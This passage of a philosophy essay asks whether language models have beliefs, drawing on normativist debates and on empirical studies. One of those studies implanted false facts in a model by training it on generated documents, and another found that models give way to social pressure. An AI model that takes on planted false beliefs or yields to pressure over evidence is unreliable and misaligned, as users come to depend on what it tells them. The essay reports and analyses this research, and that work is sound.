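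The arithmetic contains no norm, but the experimenters still have to choose the messages. Guo and Cui say that the evidence must be "genuinely relevant" and that the pressure must add no relevant fact, and they screened every scenario for both beforehand. A third of the scenarios use pressure from an authority or organisation. If a senior doctor insists on antibiotics, a sensible colleague might suspect that the doctor knows something, so a message that passed the screening may still carry a little evidence.

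### Holding on against good arguments

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a model believes facts that engineers have implanted in it. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, from plausible news items to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods, which were persuasive prompts, direct edits to the weights, and further training on 40,000 generated documents that treated the fact as true. Then they tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven after learning that cakes bake at 450°F. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and they had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact for four turns.

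When challenged, models often abandoned claims implanted by prompts but mostly kept those implanted by training on documents, except for some of the most absurd. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Like Schwitzgebel's Ellen, it neither clearly believes the claim nor clearly fails to believe it.

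Claude 4 Sonnet also judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false version, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. For questions about events after the model's training data ended, they left out refusals, which made up about 20% of the trained model's answers and 50% of the original model's. These exceptions don't depend on what anyone ought to believe.

However, the scoring makes no exception for a model that changes its mind in response to evidence. The implanted facts were false, so many of the arguments against them were presumably good, yet a model that gave in to those arguments scored as believing *less* deeply. Under Schwitzgebel's stability condition, the same change of mind would not count against the belief. Leaving out the exception makes sense for engineers who want an implanted fact to last, but it means the score can't distinguish a deep belief from a dogmatic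 one.

Slocum and colleagues define depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. A tester could use this comparison to handle the exceptions, by having an equally persuasive opponent argue against an ordinarily learned fact and excusing the model for giving up the implanted fact to the same extent. The standard would then depend on how the model treats its other beliefs, so the tester wouldn't have to say how it ought to treat them.

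### Who chose the exceptions?

| Study | Disposition tested | Main deviations excused | Who decided, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamin and colleagues | acting on reported probabilities | noise, unusual preferences | the researchers, by a formula for "near-rational" agents |
| Smolin and Wilder | answering and deciding as if from one degree of belief | noise, framing effects, unreadable answers | a model fitted to the data, within limits taken from decision theory |
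| *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* | naming the attribute that drives a choice | near-ties, in part | the size of the gap between fitted influences |
| Sokol and colleagues | affirming a basic truth under attack | hypotheticals, admissions of uncertainty | the researchers, who also chose what a model "should reasonably" hold fixed |
| Shapira and colleagues | keeping or revising an answer | revisions with good support | the researchers: "warranted" |
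| Guo and Cui | moving with evidence or pressure | movement caused by evidence | the researchers: "genuinely relevant" |
| Slocum and colleagues | using and defending an implanted fact | ambiguous answers, some refusals | a second language model, following the researchers' rules |

Each study's list of exceptions is short and adequate for its own experiment. In the first three studies, the information stays the same and the exceptions are statistical or mathematical. Normative words appear when the experimenters challenge the model or tell it something new, though Slocum and colleagues avoid them by making no exception for evidence.

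The normative words are easier to replace in some studies than in others. Shapira and colleagues could define support by a source's stated accuracy and lose very little. Guo and Cui could measure relevance in medical scenarios by how much more common a finding is among patients with the disease than among those without it. The word "reasonably" in Sokol and colleagues' study seems harder to replace, because frequencies don't show how far a sceptical argument should lower anyone's confidence that 2 + 2 = 4.

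### Belief or acceptance?

A model could do well in many of these experiments by merely *accepting* the relevant propositions, without believing anything. To accept a proposition, in Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as a basis for action whether or not one believes it. A nurse who thinks that an unlabelled bottle probably contains saline may still treat it as poison until somebody has checked. She would not take this precaution if she only needed the bottle as a paperweight. What she accepts depends on what is at stake, even though her belief about the bottle stays the same until she gets new evidence.

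In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that probes of a model's internal activity can't distinguish belief from acceptance. Like beliefs, accepted propositions affect what a system does, appear across many subjects and have to be coherent to some degree. An internal representation could therefore meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards and still be an acceptance.

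Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied those standards to a range of models. Their probes were good at detecting truth in large models, and shifting internal activity in the direction a probe had found reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was moderate, and the probes worked across subjects when trained on diverse data. This is good evidence that the models use internal representations of truth. By Friedman and Duede's argument, it does not yet show that those representations are beliefs, because nobody has varied the evidence and the practical stakes to see which makes a difference.

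Smolin and Wilder's experiment partly addresses this by varying the stakes. Some prompts made a missed case of kidney disease twice as bad as a false alarm, and others made it up to nineteen times as bad, which lowers the probability of disease at which acting becomes worthwhile from 33% to 5%. If a model's underlying state had shifted with the stakes, its decisions would have departed from these thresholds. The departures were smallest in the strongest models, as expected if those models had beliefs. But the stakes were only numbers in a prompt, and the evidence about each patient stayed the same.

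Guo and Cui vary the evidence and record a model's stated probability separately from the action it recommends. If financial pressure changed the recommendation but not the probability, that would look like acceptance. A tester could combine the two designs by adding a test result of known diagnostic value to a patient's file and separately varying how serious a mistake would be. If the result is three times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it, it triples the odds that the patient has the disease. A believer's stated probability should rise to match, however serious a mistake would be. This test can be stated without a term for good reasons, because the result's diagnostic value can be calculated from hospital records. A tester using it would still misjudge a model that had noticed that the result meant something different for this patient.

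## If the normative wording has to stay, can AI systems have beliefs?

Suppose no measurement can replace "good reason" in every case, so the criterion for belief has to keep a normative word. Philosophers who would conclude from this that language models have no beliefs must also show that the models fail the normative condition. How hard that is depends on what the condition demands.

### Why belief might be normative

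McHugh and Whiting, in *Recent Work on the Normativity of Belief*, define normativism as the view that being subject to norms is part of the essence of belief. This view is about what belief is, so it doesn't settle how to word a criterion. Being H₂O is part of the essence of water, but people could pick out water long before they had the concept of hydrogen. Similarly, a normativist could accept a criterion without normative words as a reliable way to pick out beliefs. Many normativists also claim that the *concept* of belief is normative, and this further claim threatens the rewording.

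Wedgwood (2007), in *Normativism defended*, holds that norms of correctness and rationality define each kind of mental attitude. On his view, anyone who has the concepts needed for a thought is disposed, other things being equal, to meet the basic rational requirements on using them. McHugh and Whiting set out an argument of his that bears directly on defeating clauses:

1. To believe anything, one must have some rational dispositions, such as a disposition to infer Q from P and "if P then Q".
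2. A perfectly rational being could have beliefs without having any irrational dispositions, so only rational dispositions are essential to belief.
3. Any form of reasoning that we describe in wholly non-normative terms will sometimes be irrational. (It is usually rational to believe a nurse, but not if she is joking.)
4. To describe reasoning that is always rational, we must therefore exclude "defeating conditions", and this notion is itself normative.

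McHugh and Whiting point out that if someone managed to describe the defeating conditions without normative words, this might only show that rationality is reducible to something non-normative, and belief could still be normative by nature.

The argument's second step is weak. The example of a perfectly rational being shows that no irrational disposition is essential to belief, but not that the essential dispositions are essential *because* they are rational. A robot that wants the pills and believes they are in the second drawer must tend to look there. Looking there is rational, but the tendency could be essential because of what it makes the robot do. A robot that believes what a nurse says as a joke still has a belief, which answers the third step just as it answers the claim that nobody can codify good reasoning.

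Zangwill (2009), in *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind*, defends a version that requires less of believers. He holds that attitudes such as belief essentially have normative properties, and that these properties concern how one attitude bears on another. For example, the experience of seeming to see a dagger essentially gives you some reason to believe there is a dagger in front of you, even if you know you are hallucinating and therefore should not believe it overall. Zangwill stresses that a person can be under such a requirement without meeting it or even being disposed to meet it.

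In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, Brandom (2018) treats the norms as part of a social practice. Someone who makes a claim undertakes a commitment, and others can always ask what entitles the speaker to it. To understand the claim that the pills are in the second drawer, a listener must know what else it commits the speaker to (that getting the pills will require the key if the drawer is locked), what would entitle the speaker to it (having seen the pills there) and what it rules out (that the pills are in the cupboard). On this view, beliefs are the commitments people express when they sincerely assert something.

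McHugh and Whiting also discuss the philosopher Nishi Shah's argument from deliberation. A patient who asks herself whether to believe that her test was clear can answer only by considering whether it *was* clear, not whether the belief would be comforting. Shah explains this by arguing that anyone who deliberates about what to believe already thinks of belief as subject to a norm of truth. The objection is that people often knowingly break norms they accept. The patient may accept that she should say only what is true and still tell her family a comforting lie, so accepting a norm of truth would not alone explain why she can't decide to believe a comforting falsehood.

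### Norms that come afterwards

Criticising people for what they believe doesn't show that belief is normative by nature. McHugh and Whiting quote Gideon Rosen's suggestion that facts about belief might be "constituted entirely from non-normative materials" and only then fall under norms that exist independently of them. Similarly, a fairground may bar anyone under 1.2 metres tall from a ride. The rule applies to a child because of her height, but it isn't part of what makes her that height.

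Schnurr (2017), in *The Unruly Mind*, explains the disagreement by contrasting being offside in football with boiling. A player is offside partly because of where he is standing and partly because of the rules, while a liquid is boiling because of its physical state alone. Schnurr denies that belief is like being offside, and argues that normativists draw the line between beliefs and other states in the wrong place.

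Normativists sometimes reply with an argument about correctness. If the robot believes the pills are in the second drawer, and they are, it follows that its belief is correct. "Correct" seems to be a normative word, but the location of the pills is not a normative fact. If nobody can derive a normative conclusion from purely non-normative premises, the statement about the robot's belief must itself be normative.

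One answer is that "correct" only sorts beliefs into true and false. McHugh and Whiting give another that works even if "correct" is normative. Suppose that we ought to promote whatever is pleasant. Then we ought to promote music because it is pleasant, but this norm comes from the general principle and not from the nature of pleasure. Similarly, the norm for belief could come from a general principle that true beliefs are correct, and not from the nature of belief.

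Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, argues that there are no special norms of belief. Doctors ought to find out the truth about cures, but this is an ordinary moral duty, like the duty to drive carefully. He imagines a man, John, who has an untreatable cancer, feels well, and does not take the test that would reveal it. Papineau thinks John does nothing wrong by continuing to believe he is healthy, if his ignorance harms nobody. His belief is "incorrect" only in the sense that it is false. Papineau compares this use of "incorrect" with the use of "best" in chess. Moving the queen may be a player's "best" move, but it does not follow that she ought to make it if winning has no value for her and would badly upset her opponent.

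Papineau also imagines a community of "schmelievers". Like us, they have states that are prompted by perception, guide their actions and have the cognitive function of tracking the truth. But they do not require one another's states to be true, and they aren't sensitive to any general norm of truth. Papineau very much doubts that our concept of belief requires sensitivity to such a norm, so he could count schmelievers as believers. He could say the same of a robot that kept track of the pills without any idea that it ought to. A hospital would still have good reason to want the robot to be right, because patients need their medicine.

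Rey (2007), in *Resisting normativism in psychology*, opposes normativism in a broad form. He takes it to imply that whether somebody thinks that fish sleep depends on a judgement about that person's goodness or rationality, of a kind that nobody needs to make in order to find out whether fish do sleep. McHugh and Whiting cite him for the point that people very often fail to meet the norms that normativists propose. In a famous experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had been a politically active student. Most people thought it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

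P(teller and feminist) ≤ P(teller)

Errors like this are not a problem for Zangwill, who does not require believers to meet the norms. Wedgwood has to explain them, and he says that people are irrational when interfering factors or abnormal conditions block their disposition to reason correctly. Linda's case provides some evidence for this, because far fewer people make the mistake when asked how many of a hundred women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. This suggests that they could reason correctly all along. But a normativist who excuses people in this way has to excuse language models on the same terms. If rewording a question removes a model's error, that is also some evidence that the model has the disposition and something interfered with it.

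### Three ways to stand under a norm

"Subject to a norm" can mean at least three things, and they make very different demands on a machine:

- A system is *describable in normative terms* if it is true to say that it is mistaken, or that it ought to have changed its mind.
- It is *disposed to conform* if it tends to do what the norm requires.
- It is *answerable* if others can properly ask it for reasons, hold it to what it has said and expect it to put its mistakes right.

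| | Describable in normative terms | Disposed to conform | Answerable to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stopped clock | yes | no | no |
| A dog expecting its dinner | yes | in part | no |
| A conspiracy theorist | yes | not about the conspiracy | yes |
| A current language model in conversation | yes | to a degree that varies by model | in part |

Even a stopped clock can be wrong, so normative descriptions apply too widely to distinguish believers from other things. Zangwill's norms are more specific, because they are requirements of rationality, but a tester cannot use them to discover whether a model has beliefs. He says that these requirements apply to someone *in virtue of* having attitudes such as belief, so a tester would have to know that the model had beliefs before concluding that the requirements applied to it.

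Zangwill's account leaves room for another way to find out whether an AI system has beliefs. He explains that a physicalist could accept the account by holding that the normative properties of attitudes are identical with physical states or realised in them. If so, the same norms apply to any two systems that are physically alike and in similar surroundings. The normativist then has to say which physical or behavioural facts bring a system under the norms, and engineers can look for those facts in a machine. The word "ought" in the criterion does not by itself exclude machines.

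Wedgwood's version depends on a disposition to conform, which testers can study. In the experiments described above, strong models often acted as if from a single degree of belief and followed reliable sources more than unreliable ones, but they also gave way to pressure. A normativist should not ask for much more than this, because requiring a model to consult the norm of truth before forming a belief would exclude people too. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss have argued that nobody can follow the rule "believe only what is true" directly, because you can't apply it to the claim that it is raining without already having decided whether it is raining. Papineau replies that the rule can still guide people indirectly, through advice such as "believe this only if your informants are experts". A model that gives more weight to experts is guided in the same indirect way, or at least behaves as if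 it were.

Answerability is harder for a machine to achieve. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* uses Brandom's distinction between being bound by a rule and merely conforming to it, and concludes that a model's resemblance to a competent speaker does not show that it follows rules. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) considers some similar objections, including that chatbots can't make assertions because they don't understand the norms of assertion. But the paper is more sympathetic to the models, and suggests that the intentions behind assertion may require only some sensitivity to what one's audience knows and needs.

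Suppose a nurse asks a language model how it knows that the pills are in the second drawer. The model can cite the ward's records, admit that they are a day old and withdraw the claim when she shows it the empty drawer. Within that conversation, this looks very much like the practice Brandom describes. But if the nurse starts a new conversation the next day, a model without stored memories can't recall what it said, so she can't hold it to its word as she could a colleague. People also tend to blame the hospital or the developer when a model's mistake does harm. These obstacles to full answerability don't seem permanent, since engineers can give a model a record of its past claims and people can change whom they hold to account. Consciousness is not obviously an obstacle for Brandom either, since he hopes his approach will help us understand the prospects of "artificial sapience" in computers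 that feel nothing.

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) follows Akeel Bilgrami in treating an agent committed to a norm as one who is prepared to accept criticism and try to do better. He points out that conformity is not a test of commitment, because people can be held to account for breaking a norm only if they have failed to conform to it. He proposes that a system is committed to a goal if and only if, when its limits change, it can change how it thinks and so keep performing as well as the new limits allow. If engineers halved the nursing robot's memory, for example, a robot committed to being right about the pills might start checking the drawer before each round instead of relying on its records.

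Fleig-Goldstein intends the test to be behavioural, so a tester could apply it without first deciding what the robot believes. The test may be too easy to pass. A chess program that searches fewer moves when its clock is running down also adapts to its limits, but few people would say it is committed to a norm of winning. He could answer that commitments vary in strength, and that the program's is weak because a different small change, such as a corrupted table of openings, would defeat it. A machine would then be answerable to some degree, like a child learning to keep promises.

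### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang draw a negative conclusion from a norm of rationality. In *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think* (2024), Stoljar and Zhang argue as follows:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. Therefore ChatGPT does not think.

The argument is valid, because nothing can be both rational and not rational. As *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) reports it, a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it ends with. In this debate, thinking means moving between states such as beliefs, so a system that could not think would have no beliefs, or at least none that led to others.

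Stoljar and Zhang support the first premise by imagining someone who "in no case at all" responds correctly to evidence. They think it would be better to say that this individual isn't a thinker than to call it a wildly irrational one. Even if they are right, the example does not establish the premise. A system that reasoned correctly 30% of the time would not be rational by their definition, which requires correct inferences in *most* cases, but it would be very different from an individual who never responds correctly to evidence.

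Gottlieb and colleagues reject the premise. They argue that making inferences is thinking, and that a teacher who marks a pupil's inference as incorrect still counts it as an inference. They support this with several theories of inference. According to one, a mind infers if its architecture contains a formal rule that takes it from one state to another, even if the rule is a bad one. Their example of a bad rule is the fallacy of reasoning from "if F then G" and "G" to "F".

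By Stoljar and Zhang's definition, however, that fallacy is often a correct inference, because the premises can *confirm* the conclusion without entailing it. Suppose that the drawer is certain to be empty if somebody has moved the pills. If the probability that somebody has moved them is 0.1, and the probability that the drawer is empty is 0.2, then finding it empty raises the first probability to

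P(moved | empty) = 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5

A better counterexample would be a mind with a rule that took it from "if F then G" and "F" to "not G". But it is much less clear that such a mind would be inferring anything, and Stoljar and Zhang could deny that it was. So the disagreement about the first premise is partly about how bad a transition between thoughts can be and still count as an inference.

The second premise rests mainly on what ChatGPT's beliefs would be about, if it had any, and not on the mistakes it made in 2024. Stoljar and Zhang think it would reason from beliefs about statistical patterns in words, which would not support conclusions about the world. Better answers from newer models do not refute this by themselves. But facts about words can be evidence about the world. If thousands of independent guidebooks list Paris as the capital of France, Paris is more likely to be the capital,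 and historians reason from documents in the same way. Stoljar and Zhang allow that a model's conclusions might also be about words, in which case its inferences could be correct. The model would then be rational by their definition, so the argument would show only that it thinks about nothing but words, not that it doesn't think.

Shapira and colleagues found that newer models place greater trust in sources with good records, which also makes it harder to deny that they respond to evidence. A defender of the second premise could say that the models were only continuing a pattern in text about reliable sources. That is possible, but "continuing a pattern" would then include doing what a person who weighs testimony would do, and the defender has to explain why this doesn't count as responding to evidence.

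### Thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the argument, but their own view is nearly as unfavorable to the idea that AI systems have beliefs. They suggest that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association, as when the thought of Paris brings France to mind. Such a transition is arational, meaning that, like a toaster, it is neither rational nor irrational. Associating Paris with France is also not the same as believing that Paris is in France.

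They base the distinction on what can change a transition. Someone who gets sick after eating lutefisk (dried fish soaked in lye) will feel nauseous at the smell of it, even after learning that the cause was poison. Argument can't remove the nausea, which fades only through *extinction*, where the person smells lutefisk repeatedly without getting sick, or *counterconditioning*, where the smell is repeatedly paired with something pleasant. A transition that responds only to these methods, and not to reasons, is probably associative.

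Gottlieb and colleagues then consider how people change a language model's behaviour. They count further training on text as extinction, because a model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" stops doing so after training on enough text in which other words follow "sleep". They count training on human ratings as counterconditioning, because a low score discourages an answer. Changing how randomly the model picks words does not act directly on any particular transition between words.

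The remaining method is talking to the model, which looks much more like giving it reasons. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that the rule is y = 2x + 1 and pair 4 with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this does not look much like associative learning. They answer that something can be a thinker's reason only if the thinker believes it, and that a model's beliefs would be stored in its weights, which do not change during a conversation. They conclude that a model can't come to believe what a user tells it, so the user's message can't be its reason for anything.

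This premise concerns how models work rather than how well older ones performed, and current models still usually keep their weights fixed during use. But the claim that all of a model's beliefs are in its weights is doubtful. A message remains available to the model for the rest of the conversation. If a nurse tells a model that the pills are in the cupboard, and it then answers questions, plans a route and updates the stock records accordingly, it has the dispositions that a dispositional criterion requires, at least until the conversation ends. Denying that it has this belief because its weights haven't changed means rejecting the criterion. The claim is even less plausible for language agents, like those in Smallville, that save what they learn in a file and use it in later sessions.

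### An argument from the structure of language models

The philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman argues that language models, because of their structure, cannot have beliefs if either of two views about norms of belief is correct. *Mere constitutivists* hold that there is a norm of belief, but only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense. *Normativists*, as she uses the word, hold something stronger. She distinguishes both from philosophers who deny that there are norms of belief in any sense.

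The result is surprising for mere constitutivism. The rules of chess are a standard example of norms that help make an activity what it is, and a chess program can obey or break them as a person can. Papineau suggests that a player must also be sensitive to the rules, but a program that rejects illegal moves seems sensitive enough. If the norm of belief is equally undemanding, something about the structure of language models must prevent that norm from applying to them.

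One possible reason to deny that AI systems have beliefs is that training gives a model's internal states the function of predicting text rather than being true. Hofweber and colleagues considered a similar point but concluded that later training could change what the states are for. Another possible reason is that a model with fixed weights cannot revise its beliefs, but this faces the objection about conversations and stored files. On a stronger form of normativism, much depends on how a believer must be subject to norms. If belief requires answerability, a model that forgets every conversation has a weak claim to having beliefs. But this argument applies only to systems built that way, and it would have to be made again for an agent that kept a record of its claims and corrected them.

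### Dogs, infants and mistakes

The more a normativist requires for belief, the more animals and people will fail to qualify, along with the machines. A one-year-old who sees her father put a toy under a blanket will look for it there, but she can't say what entitles her to think it is there. In Papineau and Tanney, Papineau counts animals and children among the problems for theories that use norms of judgement to explain what beliefs are about. Brandom can reply that infants and animals have *sentience*, a kind of awareness, without *sapience*, which comes with giving and asking for reasons. Zangwill suggests that animals and small children may fear a bear or want to swim without having attitudes towards whole propositions.

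Neither reply fully explains the search for the toy. The child acts as if she takes the toy to be under the blanket, which could be false. A normativist can say that she has a simpler, belief-like state. But then a nursing robot that heads for the second drawer can have that state too, and the state would explain most of what people want to explain by saying that the robot believes something. The normativist would have shown that the robot lacks a status that infants also lack.

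Opponents of normativism have the different problem of explaining what makes a belief *mistaken*. Being false is not enough, because during a drill the robot can falsely suppose that the pills are in the cupboard without making a mistake. Papineau would appeal to what beliefs are for, but for a language model that depends on how one interprets its training. Dispositionalists already use reliance to distinguish believing from imagining, so they can say that a mistaken belief is a false state on which the system relies.

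That covers false beliefs, but a belief can also be true and badly founded. Suppose the robot concludes from the colour of a visitor's coat that the pills are in the cupboard, and they happen to be there. A normativist will say that the robot ought not to have believed it. Papineau can reply that the hospital has reason to object only because the same method will probably send the robot to the wrong place next time. This seems a good enough explanation for the hospital case, but it leaves nothing to criticise if the robot forms one such belief about the kings of ancient Assyria, never acts on it and never tells anybody. Papineau accepts that consequence. Anyone who finds it hard to accept has some reason to be a normativist, whatever they think about machines.
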